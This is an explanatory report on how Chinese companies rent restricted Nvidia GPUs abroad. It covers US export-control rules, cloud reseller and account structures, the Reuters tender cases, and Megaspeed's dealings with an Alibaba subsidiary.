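# Resellers, GPU rental marketplaces and intermediated accounts that hide Chinese cloud customers

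## How computing power is rented, and who stands between the chip and its user

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over the internet. A customer pays a provider for time on machines in the provider's data centre, which may be on another continent. The machines that matter for artificial intelligence are servers built around graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the best ones, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Chinese companies that cannot buy these chips have rented them abroad, often through a reseller, a foreign subsidiary, a small cloud firm or an online marketplace. Each added intermediary makes it harder to tell from the chip owner's records whose work is running on the chips.

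"Chinese customer" here means a company that has its headquarters in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) does. The citizenship of the people who run or work for the company does not matter. A Singapore company with an all-Singaporean staff is a Chinese customer if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Hangzhou, but a Chinese citizen who runs a start-up based in Toronto is not.

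### What a customer gets when it rents a GPU

The smallest unit a cloud provider rents is a virtual machine. The provider's software divides one physical server among several customers, giving each what looks like a separate computer with one or two GPUs. A customer can also rent a whole server, typically with eight GPUs, and install its own operating system. The largest option is a reserved cluster, in which one customer holds dozens to thousands of servers, joined by a very fast internal network, for months or years. Training a large AI model requires a cluster because the GPUs must constantly exchange intermediate results. A virtual machine is enough for experiments or for running a small model.

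Providers have much more contact with customers for some of these products than for others. Someone renting a single GPU for an afternoon may need only an email address and a payment card. Renting a cluster involves a negotiated contract, a deposit and months of discussion between engineers, so the provider gets to know the people it deals with quite well, though they may be intermediaries.

In each case, the customer logs in remotely, copies its program and data to the rented machine, starts the job, and downloads the results, such as a model's weights (the long list of numbers that training produces). Nothing physical crosses a border, even when the customer is in Beijing and the chip is in a Malaysian data centre.

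### What the US controls covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, decides which chips need a licence largely by a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. Compute Law Blog gives the formula as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates the chip can do each second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication followed by an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working with.

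The fastest version of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs roughly 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's specifications. This gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (2 × 495 × 16). The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, which are half as long but which the chip processes twice as fast. Where the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts, according to a guide to the rules by CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET put the threshold for a full licence requirement at a TPP of 4,800 for data-centre chips, or 1,600 if the chip also has high performance per square millimetre. The H100's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold. So is that of the later H200, which has the same processing performance and more memory, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*.

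TPP can also be added up across chips, so it roughly measures how much computing power someone is renting. The rule that BIS brought into force on 19 November 2026 sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, equal to about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

US export controls depend on where a chip is going as well as how powerful it is. BIS's Country Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Macau is not on the list, so the rules name it separately. Hong Kong counts as part of China for export control purposes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At first the controls depended only on the place of delivery, so a Chinese company could still have chips shipped to a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS closed that route in November 2023 with a headquarters test. An exporter needs a licence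 to send advanced chips to any company, wherever it is located, if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. CSET expected BIS to deny a licence for H100s going to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, for example, and to weigh one for a Tencent subsidiary in Germany case by case.

Since then, some controls have loosened and others have stayed in place. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of exports to China of chips below 21,000 TPP, including the H200. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. In 2025, BIS stopped enforcing a broader rule that had absorbed part of the headquarters test, which left some doubt about whether the test still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on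 31 May that it had applied all along. The guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already had, though Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) pointed out that BIS had not defined the term.

By the end of 2023, a Chinese company needed a US licence to own these chips almost anywhere in the world but could rent them without one.

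### Why renting was not exporting

The gap goes back to October 2008, when cloud computing was new and a company asked BIS whether selling computing capacity over the internet fell under the export rules. BIS (2009) answered that it did not, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about the customer's nationality, and would not normally be the exporter if a foreign user took the results of a computation out of the United States. Five years later, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that stays on a US server while a foreign user sends it data and gets processed data back. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), until November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centres from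 giving remote access to users in places where shipping the same chips would have needed a licence.

BIS knew about the gap early on. A commenter on its first chip controls warned that Chinese workloads could move to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it shared the concern and was still evaluating its response, which took another three years.

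Remote rental was generally lawful, but there were exceptions. Under the 2009 opinion, a US person needs a licence to provide a computing service that they know will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. In a policy statement of May 2025, BIS (2025) explained how this kind of exception applied to AI. Supplying chips to a cloud provider, or supporting the training itself, could need a licence if the supplier knew that the provider would train a model for a Chinese-headquartered party and that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. "Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness of a high probability, and a company may not deliberately avoid learning the facts.

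There are two further doubts about the older deals. The first is how well BIS's 2009 reasoning fits an AI cluster. The company that wrote to BIS described a cloud in which software constantly shifted jobs among machines, so nobody could tell which user was on which computer. BIS therefore held that one set of access restrictions, covering nationals of a few countries, did not apply to such clouds. A reserved cluster, by contrast, is a known set of machines with a known tenant. BIS's main holding, that a service is not a shipment, does not depend on this difference, but the agency plainly had a different kind of system in mind. The second doubt concerns the purchase of the chips. As BIS put it in May 2026, the headquarters test covers chips that are "for" a Chinese-headquartered company. If a cloud firm orders a thousand servers because a single Chinese tenant has already agreed to take all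 of them, it is arguable whom the servers are for. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments, so that status remains unsettled.

### The chain from chip maker to end user

Several companies can stand between a rented GPU and its user. The table shows a long version of this chain, but many are shorter, and one company can fill several roles. A "neocloud" is a company, usually young, whose main business is renting out AI chips. The "customer of record" is whoever signs the contract and appears in the provider's account system, and the "end user" is the organisation whose work runs on the chips.

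| Party | What it does | What it normally knows about the next party |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs the GPU and sells it, mostly to server makers | The server maker, and for big orders often the cloud company that will get the servers |
| Server maker | Builds the GPUs into servers | The buyer's name, the delivery address and whatever the buyer certifies about use |
| Data-centre owner | Provides the building, power and cooling | The company leasing the space and how much power it draws, but not that company's customers |
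| Neocloud | Owns or leases the servers and rents out time on them | The name, contract and payment details of its direct customer |
| Reseller | Buys capacity and sells it on under its own contract and bill | Its own customer, whose name it may be alone in holding |
| Customer of record | Signs for the capacity and holds the account | The end user, often its own parent, affiliate or client |
| End user | Runs the work | |

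When a reseller signs with a neocloud, the reseller is the neocloud's customer of record, and the company that buys from the reseller appears only in the reseller's books. If that company is also a reseller, the end user appears only in the second reseller's books.

Each company in the supply chain knows the companies it deals with directly and has to take their word about the rest. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises chip and server sellers to find out whether the customer will use the goods, stock them, resell them or rent out access to them. If the customer will resell, the seller should get the next customer's name and address. If the customer is not the end user, the seller should ask who is, and where that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A cloud provider should attest that it is not giving Chinese-headquartered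 parties access to the chips for training AI models. Sellers don't learn any of this in the ordinary course of an order, and if they learn it at all, it is through a signed statement from the next company in the chain.

BIS suggests some checks that do not rely on the buyer's word, such as visits to the data centre or independent auditors. It also singles out sites above 10 megawatts for extra scrutiny, since they can house enough chips for large training runs. A visit shows that the servers are where they should be and that the building has the power to run them, but not who is logged in.

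The neocloud is closest to the computing work but may not be able to see what that work is. In 2008, a company wrote to BIS that a cloud provider could not see which application its customer was running. This remains broadly true when a customer rents whole servers and installs its own system. The provider can see how hard the machines are working and how much data goes in and out, but it relies on paperwork to identify who is behind the job.

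### Disclosed, unnamed and falsely described clients

Reports about Chinese use of foreign chips tend to group very different dealings together. Suppose a reseller in Singapore rents 200 servers from a neocloud in Malaysia, and a company in Shanghai will use them.

A reseller may tell the neocloud who its client is. The neocloud can then screen the name against sanctions lists and decide whether it wants the business. Such a reseller may exist because it speaks the client's language, takes payment in the client's currency or gets a bulk discount. Chinese companies did not always need a reseller. *Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips from Google and Microsoft* (heise online, 2024) relayed a report by The Information that Microsoft was renting servers with A100 and H100 chips to Chinese companies from data centres outside China.

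The reseller may instead say only that it has clients of its own, and the neocloud does not ask further. The Shanghai company's name appears nowhere in the neocloud's files. Before November 2026 this was generally lawful under US export rules, with the exceptions already described, because the provider had no general duty to ask and nobody had told it anything untrue. The practice seems to have been common. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, an August 2026 article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says that buyers rarely name their Chinese clients, and that those clients keep their distance even though the rules permit the arrangement.

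The legal position changes if the neocloud asks who will use the servers and the reseller lies, for example by signing a certificate that no user has its headquarters in China. If the neocloud passes that certificate to a server maker, which relies on it to ship the servers, the false statement becomes part of an export. US regulations forbid false statements to officials in connection with an export, including statements made through another company. The reseller may also have broken its contract and committed fraud under local law, regardless of how the export rules treat renting.

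A client is falsely described, rather than just unnamed, when a specific party makes a false statement about it. A company register that traces a Singapore firm to a Shanghai parent identifies the client, but it does not show that anyone lied. Showing that requires the certificate, account form or email that contains the statement, and journalists and outside researchers seldom obtain these. Smuggling is a separate matter because the chips themselves move into China. When the BIS enforcement office began a review in the summer of 2026, it listed countries where black markets ship chips to China separately from countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely.

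### Why a lawful customer might keep its distance

If renting was legal, hiding it can look like a sign of guilt. There are other explanations, some with better support than others.

Companies could see that the law was about to change. CSET predicted in 2023 that remote access would be among the next issues Washington addressed, and by August 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give BIS authority over it. A Chinese company planning a two-year training programme therefore had reason to keep quiet about where its computing power came from, as did its provider, which risked being cited by legislators as an example.

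Suppliers' conditions probably mattered more in day-to-day business. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told sellers to treat it as a red flag if a cloud provider "does not or cannot affirm" that its users have no headquarters in China. That made openly Chinese clients a liability for a neocloud buying more GPUs, even though serving them broke no rule. Leaving a client unnamed let the neocloud avoid telling its supplier that the client was Chinese. The same pressure can lead a provider to describe such a client falsely, because a provider that needs more chips will at some point have to answer a question about its users' headquarters on a form.

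Another risk is the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. BIS warned in its May 2025 policy statement that it could add foreign parties for training AI models on behalf of Chinese-headquartered companies if the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, "even where no violation of the EAR [Export Administration Regulations] occurs". A listing can cripple a company that depends on US technology. Companies were at least harder to single out if they kept their distance from the chips.

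Avoiding publicity and ordinary commercial secrecy are also plausible motives, though this is an inference from how the industry works, not from documents in which companies give their reasons. A neocloud preparing to list its shares may not want headlines about Chinese tenants. AI developers anywhere would rather not reveal the size of their clusters to rivals, since it gives a fair idea of the model they are about to train. Cloud contracts routinely bind both sides to confidentiality, and American companies keep such details quiet too.

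## Resellers of accounts with the large cloud providers

A company can use Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud without dealing with the provider directly. All three run partner programmes, in which approved companies buy cloud services and resell them with additions such as technical support or billing in the local currency. These programmes serve ordinary clients worldwide.

### Whose name is on the account

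Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, can sell through a distributor, which supplies smaller resellers, which in turn supply the clients. The standard reseller contract from AWS (2018) also lets a reseller sell to further sellers below it, so three companies may stand between AWS and the end user. Membership of AWS's partner network does not by itself give a company the right to resell.

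AWS lets a distributor group many member accounts, in which clients run their work, under one management account, also called the payer account. Under consolidated billing, AWS adds up the usage of all the member accounts and sends one bill to the payer account. The distributor pays AWS and invoices the reseller, which invoices the client at whatever price the two have agreed.

Under AWS's programme terms (2021), a member account belongs either to the client or to the distributor, in which case the client only gets a login. AWS's *Program Guide for End Customers* (2024) confirms that some distributors may still use the second arrangement. According to AWS's cloud operations blog, a separate programme for resellers that buy directly from AWS has the same two models.

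| | Client's own account | Seller's account |
|---|---|---|
| Company name on the account | Client | Distributor or direct reseller |
| Email domain on the account | Client | Distributor or direct reseller |
| Billing address and tax details | Distributor or direct reseller | Distributor or direct reseller |
| Agreement with AWS that governs use | Client's | Distributor's or direct reseller's |
| Root login, which can change anything in the account | Client | The seller, which may pass it on |

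In the first arrangement, AWS has a contract with the client and can contact it directly, though the billing address is the reseller's. In the second, the client has no contract with AWS and its name does not appear on the account. The client may never speak to AWS, because some resellers provide all technical support themselves and AWS bars those resellers from naming the client as a support contact.

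The distributor is often better placed than AWS to link a client to its cloud usage. AWS tells clients that the distributor can always see their usage and invoices, so a distributor that looks at its invoices can see that a client has started renting GPU servers. In one of two operating modes, the distributor also controls what the accounts can do and may have access to the client's data.

A newer form of resale makes the client more visible to AWS. AWS (2025) announced in November 2025 that partners could use "Billing Transfer". The partner takes over the bill, but the client keeps control of its own management account. Previously, a reseller might put many clients' accounts under one management account. AWS's *Best practices* now says that each organisation whose bill a partner takes over should serve a single customer, and that this customer should hold the root login. A client that sets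 up a new organisation must also provide its own payment method, which gives AWS one more piece of information about it.

### What the reseller must tell the provider

AWS can learn who a client is even when the account is not in the client's name. The 2021 terms require distributors to send AWS a monthly report on every account in the programme, including those in the distributor's own name. The report gives the account number, the client's company name, email domain, city, region, postal code and country, whether the client is a business or a public body, and which reseller serves it. First Distribution, a South African distributor, repeats this list in its current terms and gives resellers two working days to answer a request for the information. It also forbids test or sample entries, which suggests that resellers had been submitting some.

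So a reseller that follows the rules does disclose its client, at least by name. It is less clear how carefully anyone checks that name. TD SYNNEX's *Reportando mis cuentas en AWS* (2026), a distributor's guide for Spanish-speaking resellers, describes the reporting mainly as a way to sort accounts by type and location so that AWS can apply the right discounts. According to the guide, resellers already had to declare each account, but mistakes in the client's details did not affect the discount. Now the details must be strictly accurate, and a reseller that makes an error loses the discount on that account. This gives resellers a financial reason to be accurate, but one with a client to hide might well accept a lower margin.

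The report also leaves out who owns the client. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company would appear as a Singapore company with a Singapore address. The software interface that partners use to register a client collects even less information. AWS's *CreateRelationship* documentation lists fields for an account number, a display name of up to 30 characters, the type of relationship and the sector, but none for country or parent company.

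The contract leaves most of the work of complying with sanctions and export controls to the reseller. In the 2018 form, the reseller promises AWS that it will follow US export law. It also confirms that no government list of restricted parties, such as the Entity List, includes the reseller, the sellers below it or the owners of any of them. The confirmation does not cover the clients. AWS had little reason under export law to ask for more, because BIS held that renting was not exporting. As late as July 2026, AWS told customers on its compliance pages that providing cloud services "is not an export-controlled activity".

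Microsoft has a more direct relationship with the client. In its Cloud Solution Provider programme, the client must accept an agreement with Microsoft before a partner can place an order, although the partner may confirm the acceptance on the client's behalf. Within 30 minutes of that confirmation, Microsoft emails the person the partner named as the client's signatory. This would alert a client that did not know about the agreement, but only if the partner gave a genuine address. Since October 2025, Microsoft has also blocked new purchases for clients whose partners confirmed acceptance before April 2023 and have not done so again.

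Microsoft's *How to add a new customer record in Partner Center* tells partners to enter the client's exact legal name and full address. Microsoft verifies new clients, usually within three business days, and blocks new purchases until it has finished. It requires a company registration number in 24 countries, including India, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. The number is optional everywhere else, including China, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. Without it, the client is harder to match to an entry in a company register, and a check on the client's owners would have to start from that entry.

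Google's system resembles Amazon's. The reseller has a parent billing account and creates a subaccount for each client. The reseller pays a single Google invoice for all the subaccounts through the parent account, according to Google's *Get started* guide for resellers. To register a client, the reseller supplies an internet domain, an organisation name, an address and a country code, as Google's *Create and manage your customer accounts using the Cloud Channel API* explains. Google collects the address "to enforce US laws and embargoes", according to its technical documentation, reproduced by the software company Pulumi. An address can show that a client is in an embargoed country, but not that its parent company is in China. None of the three cloud companies asks for the parent company in its instructions for registering a client.

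### The Chinese tenders that Reuters found

The most detailed public evidence of Chinese organisations buying through such intermediaries comes from tender documents, which Chinese public bodies often publish in open databases. In August 2024, Reuters' *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI* described a review of more than 50 such documents, most from the previous year. It found that at least 11 state-linked organisations had sought restricted US chips or AI models through the cloud. The table draws on Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud for access*, published with the article, and uses Reuters' exchange rate for dollar figures.

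| Buyer | What it sought | Sum | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | AWS account with access to A100 and H100 servers | 200,000 yuan ($28,000) | Yunda Technology |
| Zhejiang Lab | AWS computing for its language model, GeoGPT | 184,000 yuan ($26,000), planned | Not named |
| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA, a chip-design body | Overseas AWS account, to use Anthropic's Claude 3 model | 600,000 yuan ($84,000) | Not named |
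| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | AWS account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s | 85,000 yuan ($12,000) | Xiamen Hanwei Software Technology |
| Chongqing Changan Automobile | Accounts for OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Not given | Sought a Microsoft-authorised retailer |
| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens (units of text) of OpenAI model use on Azure | Not given | Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology |
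| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Suzhou institute | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Not given | Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management |
| Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) | One server with eight A100s for four months | 196,000 yuan ($27,000) | Shenzhen Yunbing Technology |
| Tsinghua University | Ten or more servers with eight A100s each | Almost 500,000 yuan ($70,000), planned | Beijing Parallel Technology |
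| China Coal Research Institute | Four A100 servers | Not given | Not named |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure, an academic database | Three-year cloud account with access to A100s | Not given | Inner Mongolia Tongfang Exploration Technology |

The four organisations that named AWS all went through Chinese intermediaries. AWS said it complies with all applicable US laws, and Reuters noted that this kind of access did not break US rules. Nvidia declined to comment on the deals, and Microsoft did not respond. OpenAI said it did not support its own services in China and that Microsoft's policies governed the Azure version. Anthropic said it did not allow users in China to access Claude, but that at the time a Chinese company's subsidiary could use it from a supported country.

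Tender documents are good evidence of what a buyer wanted, and sometimes of who won the contract, but weaker evidence of what anyone used. Zhejiang Lab told Reuters that it had not gone through with its purchase, a claim Reuters could not confirm. Reuters also could not establish whether the coal institute or Changan had bought anything. AWS said that most of the Fujian college's contract was for skills training and that the small cloud portion used none of the restricted chips. Shenzhen University is the only one of the four AWS cases in which the documents record an undisputed payment for access to restricted chips.

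The entries for the last five organisations in the table are harder to interpret because Reuters does not link any of them to a US cloud provider. In the largest case, USTC's 500 servers, the procurement document did not name a provider and Reuters could not identify one. Chinese data centres could buy A100s legally until October 2022, and smugglers brought in more after that, so these suppliers may have been renting out machines inside China. If they were, the tenders are not evidence of remote access to chips abroad.

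The sample also leans towards organisations that have to publish their purchases, which private AI developers in Beijing or Hangzhou do not have to do. The tenders therefore show how universities and state bodies bought computing power, but they show very little about the companies that train China's leading models.

It is unclear how much AWS knew. The tenders do not show whether the intermediaries were authorised AWS resellers, or whether they had reported their clients' names. AWS's reply about the Fujian college shows that it could find out what had been used under a particular contract once a journalist asked. It may have had the college's name on file or asked the supplier. AWS knew that it had Chinese customers. Two former executives told Reuters that it had sales teams dedicated to them, in China and abroad. After Reuters got in touch, Amazon added notes to dozens of Chinese-language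 posts saying that some services were not available in its China regions. It also removed several promotional posts, including one that named a Chinese gaming company as a user of Claude.

In these cases, the intermediary did not make the client look foreign. The suppliers were Chinese companies, and the buyers had published their plans online, which an organisation trying to avoid notice would probably not have done. The intermediaries may have helped mainly with practical problems, such as paying in yuan and getting an account that worked outside AWS's China regions.

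### Ready-made and borrowed accounts

Some of the tenders asked suppliers to provide an "account". The chip-design centre bought an overseas AWS account, and China National Knowledge Infrastructure wanted a cloud account for three years. These could be ordinary resales under a partner programme, or a person or firm abroad may have opened the account in its own name, with its own address and payment details, for someone else to use.

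An authorised distributor may lawfully give a client the login to an AWS account that carries the distributor's name. A company with no right to resell can do the same with its own account, so the two arrangements can look alike technically. But the authorised distributor has agreed to tell AWS who the client is, and the reseller must ensure that the client does not sell or transfer the login to anyone except its own agents or subcontractors. The unauthorised seller reports nothing, so AWS's records contain only the name of whoever opened the account.

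AWS allows a reseller to open an account on a client's behalf only with the client's written permission. The reseller must register the account with the client's full legal name and an email address issued by the client. If the reseller breaks these rules, AWS treats the account as the reseller's own. AWS says its general customer agreement also makes the account holder responsible for what its end users do. These clauses establish whom AWS can hold liable, but they do not help it detect when another organisation is using the machines.

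The evidence for a trade in borrowed accounts with GPU access is thin. The Reuters tenders show that Chinese institutions sought ready-made accounts, and that one of them, Shenzhen University, paid for an account because of the GPUs it gave access to. They do not show in whose name the supplier had opened the account, whether AWS had approved the supplier, whether anyone gave AWS false information, or how large the trade was.

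The market for accounts with AI models is better documented. The news digest *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* relays a report by the think tank ChinaTalk on a network of sellers who give developers in China access to US models, reportedly for as little as a tenth of the normal price. Some collect accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers or false identities to get through sign-up checks, and proxy servers pass the developers' requests to the models. The ChinaTalk report relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, but Anthropic separately said it had detected 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its models. GPU accounts are probably less suited to trade on this scale. A seller can split one model account among many customers who each send a few requests, and can quickly replace it if the provider closes it. Someone who rents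 a server for weeks keeps data and unfinished work on it, and loses access to both if the account disappears.

### What this route is good for

The sums in the tenders indicate roughly how much computing each institution could rent. SUSTech paid about $27,000 for one eight-GPU server for four months, or roughly $1.20 per GPU per hour. At that price, Shenzhen University, which spent almost the same amount, could have rented one such server for about as long, and Tsinghua's budget would have covered ten servers for a month. The Fujian college's $12,000 would have paid for a cluster of 4,000 A100s for only about two and a half hours, so the 4,000 in its tender must be the size of the cluster the account could reach, not the number of GPUs the college was renting.

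One or a few servers are enough to adapt an existing model to a new purpose or serve a modest number of users, but not to train a leading model. Resold accounts also work well for hosted models, which run on the provider's machines while the customer pays by the token. Sichuan University ordered this kind of access. The customer does not need to rent a GPU, but must satisfy both the model developer's and the cloud provider's rules on who may use the model.

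Large GPU orders are harder than small ones to place through a reseller. Cloud providers limit how many GPU servers an account can start, and the limit for a new account is often very low. The customer has to ask for an increase, and the provider can refuse or ask what the machines are for. When a distributor holds the payer account, it may make the request itself. Westcon-Comstor's *Extended AWS billing terms* list "service limit increases" among the tasks it handles for resellers and their clients. The client then doesn't have to deal with the provider directly, but the provider still learns that someone wants many GPUs and can ask the distributor who it is.

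Credit is another obstacle. First Distribution holds its resellers liable for everything their clients use, including unauthorised use, and lets them resell only up to a credit limit. A reseller has to submit audited accounts to raise the limit. At SUSTech's price, USTC's 500 servers would have cost about $3.4 million a month. A small intermediary, such as one that supplies a single university account, would struggle to get that much credit and would risk a serious loss if the client failed to pay.

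Distributors also have sales territories. First Distribution may sell AWS services only to customers in 36 African countries, so a reseller that buys from it could not openly supply a company in Shanghai. But the restriction depends on where the customer is, so a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Mauritius would presumably qualify.

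## Foreign subsidiaries and shell companies as the customer of record

Instead of using a reseller, a Chinese company can set up its own company in Singapore, the Cayman Islands or almost anywhere else and have that company sign the cloud contract. The provider then has a customer with a foreign name, address and bank account.

### What it takes to register a company

Under Singapore's Companies Act, a company needs only a shareholder (which may be a foreign company), a director who ordinarily lives in Singapore, a company secretary, a registered office in the country and at least one dollar of share capital. It does not need employees, customers or equipment. Foreign owners usually hire a local corporate services firm to register the company, and the same firm can often supply the director, secretary and address.

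A nominee director sits on a board on someone else's behalf. This is legal and common, since many foreign owners have nobody living in Singapore. But the director named in the register may be a professional who serves many companies and knows little about any of them, and the public entry does not show whose instructions the director follows.

Anyone can buy a company's profile from Singapore's registry, the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA). The profile lists the company's current and former names, registered address, declared line of business, directors and immediate shareholders. If a shareholder is a Cayman company, the search has to continue in the Cayman Islands, where the public can find a company's name, status and registered office but not its shareholders. The registered office is usually the address of a service firm that acts for many other companies. Both governments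 collect information about beneficial owners, but a cloud provider in Malaysia cannot simply look it up.

A Cayman company in the ownership chain is weak evidence that anyone is hiding. Chinese technology groups that raise money abroad have long put a Cayman company at the top, because the islands levy no corporate income tax and international investors are used to their company law. Alibaba Group Holding, the group's listed parent, is a Cayman company with its headquarters in Hangzhou. A provider that checked only places of registration could therefore trace an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore up to the parent without finding a company registered in China.

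### Operating subsidiaries and shells

An operating subsidiary has staff, premises and customers of its own. Lazada, Alibaba's online shopping company in South-East Asia, would need computers even if Alibaba trained no AI models. A shell company has no business beyond holding assets or contracts for its owner.

A group may use a shell company for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a billion-dollar commitment out of the accounts of its shopping business or limiting what a supplier can claim if a deal goes wrong. A provider that asks for a customer's financial statements can usually tell if the customer is a shell, because the statements show little besides money coming in from the parent and going out to the provider.

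Knowing whether the customer is an operating subsidiary or a shell company is of limited help in identifying the end user. An operating subsidiary can rent ten servers for itself and a thousand for its parent under the same contract, and its real offices and staff make the larger order look more plausible. If the customer is a shell, the provider at least knows that the work is for someone else, since a company without engineers does not train models.

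### The cases reported in 2023

Chinese AI companies were using both subsidiaries and cloud rental soon after the first chip controls. *Restricted Chips Slip Through*, a news digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises what the Financial Times found in 2023. SenseTime, a face-recognition company that was cut off from US chips in 2019, was buying hardware through subsidiaries that the restrictions did not cover. It said it complied with international trade standards. Several employees said iFlytek, a voice-recognition company under similar restrictions, was paying other companies for access to A100 chips. An executive at a cloud provider in Shenzhen said many customers had approached the provider through shell companies.

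SenseTime could buy through subsidiaries because adding a company to the Entity List does not automatically cover its subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule in September 2025 to extend listings to affiliates but then suspended it, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027. The headquarters test for advanced chips does not have this gap, because it follows ownership up to the ultimate parent, but it did not stop subsidiaries from renting the chips.

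### Megaspeed and its owners

The best-documented case of a subsidiary renting for its parent involves Alibaba and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based neocloud. Bloomberg reported much of it in 2025 and 2026, and other news organisations have since added evidence from company filings and internal records.

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its current name in March 2023, according to a Reuters explainer in AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that it had split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner in November 2023. Over the next two years, by Bloomberg's count, Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and the company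 became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. It has three subsidiaries in Malaysia and others in Indonesia, Thailand, Australia and the United States.

Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, traced Megaspeed's ownership through ACRA's records. In March 2023, Megaspeed passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is another name of Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's managing director. In November 2023, a new Singapore company called Swiftdata became Megaspeed's sole shareholder. The two companies have the same sole director and the same company secretary. When Liang visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, an interior design firm had occupied it for more than four years. The firm's co-founder did not know Swiftdata and thought somebody must have used the address without telling him. The design firm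 has the same company secretary as Swiftdata, which may explain the shared address.

Megaspeed's list of directors did not reliably show who ran the company. According to Liang, Alice Huang was a director only from March to November 2023, but the US Department of Justice (2026) describes her as chief executive in June 2025, when US and Singaporean officials interviewed her. Anyone screening the company's directors in 2024 would have missed her. Her absence from the list need not be improper, since a chief executive does not have to be a director.

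Liang reports that Megaspeed's assets grew from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, while its liabilities grew from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion. Megaspeed must therefore have acquired nearly everything with money it owed to others, which raises the question of where that money came from.

### Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed

Much of that money seems to have come from Alibaba. The Next Web reported in August 2026, citing documents that Bloomberg had reviewed, that Alibaba gets access to Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed. The two companies deal through a Singaporean shell controlled by a Cayman Islands company that Alibaba ultimately owns. The shell is almost certainly Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that other reporters later identified as a Megaspeed customer. Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe Alibaba as Megaspeed's primary customer in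 *MegaSpeed*, an entry in a review of cloud companies.

*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Apex dates from July 2023 and is registered at Lazada One, a building that Alibaba and Lazada lease. It also reports that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, pledged equipment and intellectual property to Apex in June 2024, giving Apex a claim on those assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for computing capacity, and that such prepayments are common in the industry.

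In December 2026, Reuters described 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 (republished by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026). The approvals total $13.3 billion, but that figure does not measure sales, because some entries overlap and others are deposits, loans or amendments. A companion piece, The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), lists the largest entries. Two of Apex's agreements closely match orders that Speedmatrix placed with Aivres, a server maker in California.

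| Apex's agreement with Megaspeed | Speedmatrix's order from Aivres |
|---|---|
| 2,248 computing modules, $445 million | 2,248 servers with H200 chips, $547 million |
| 44,820 petaflops of extra capacity by 28 February 2026, $1.1 billion | 249 systems with GB300 Blackwell chips, $804 million |

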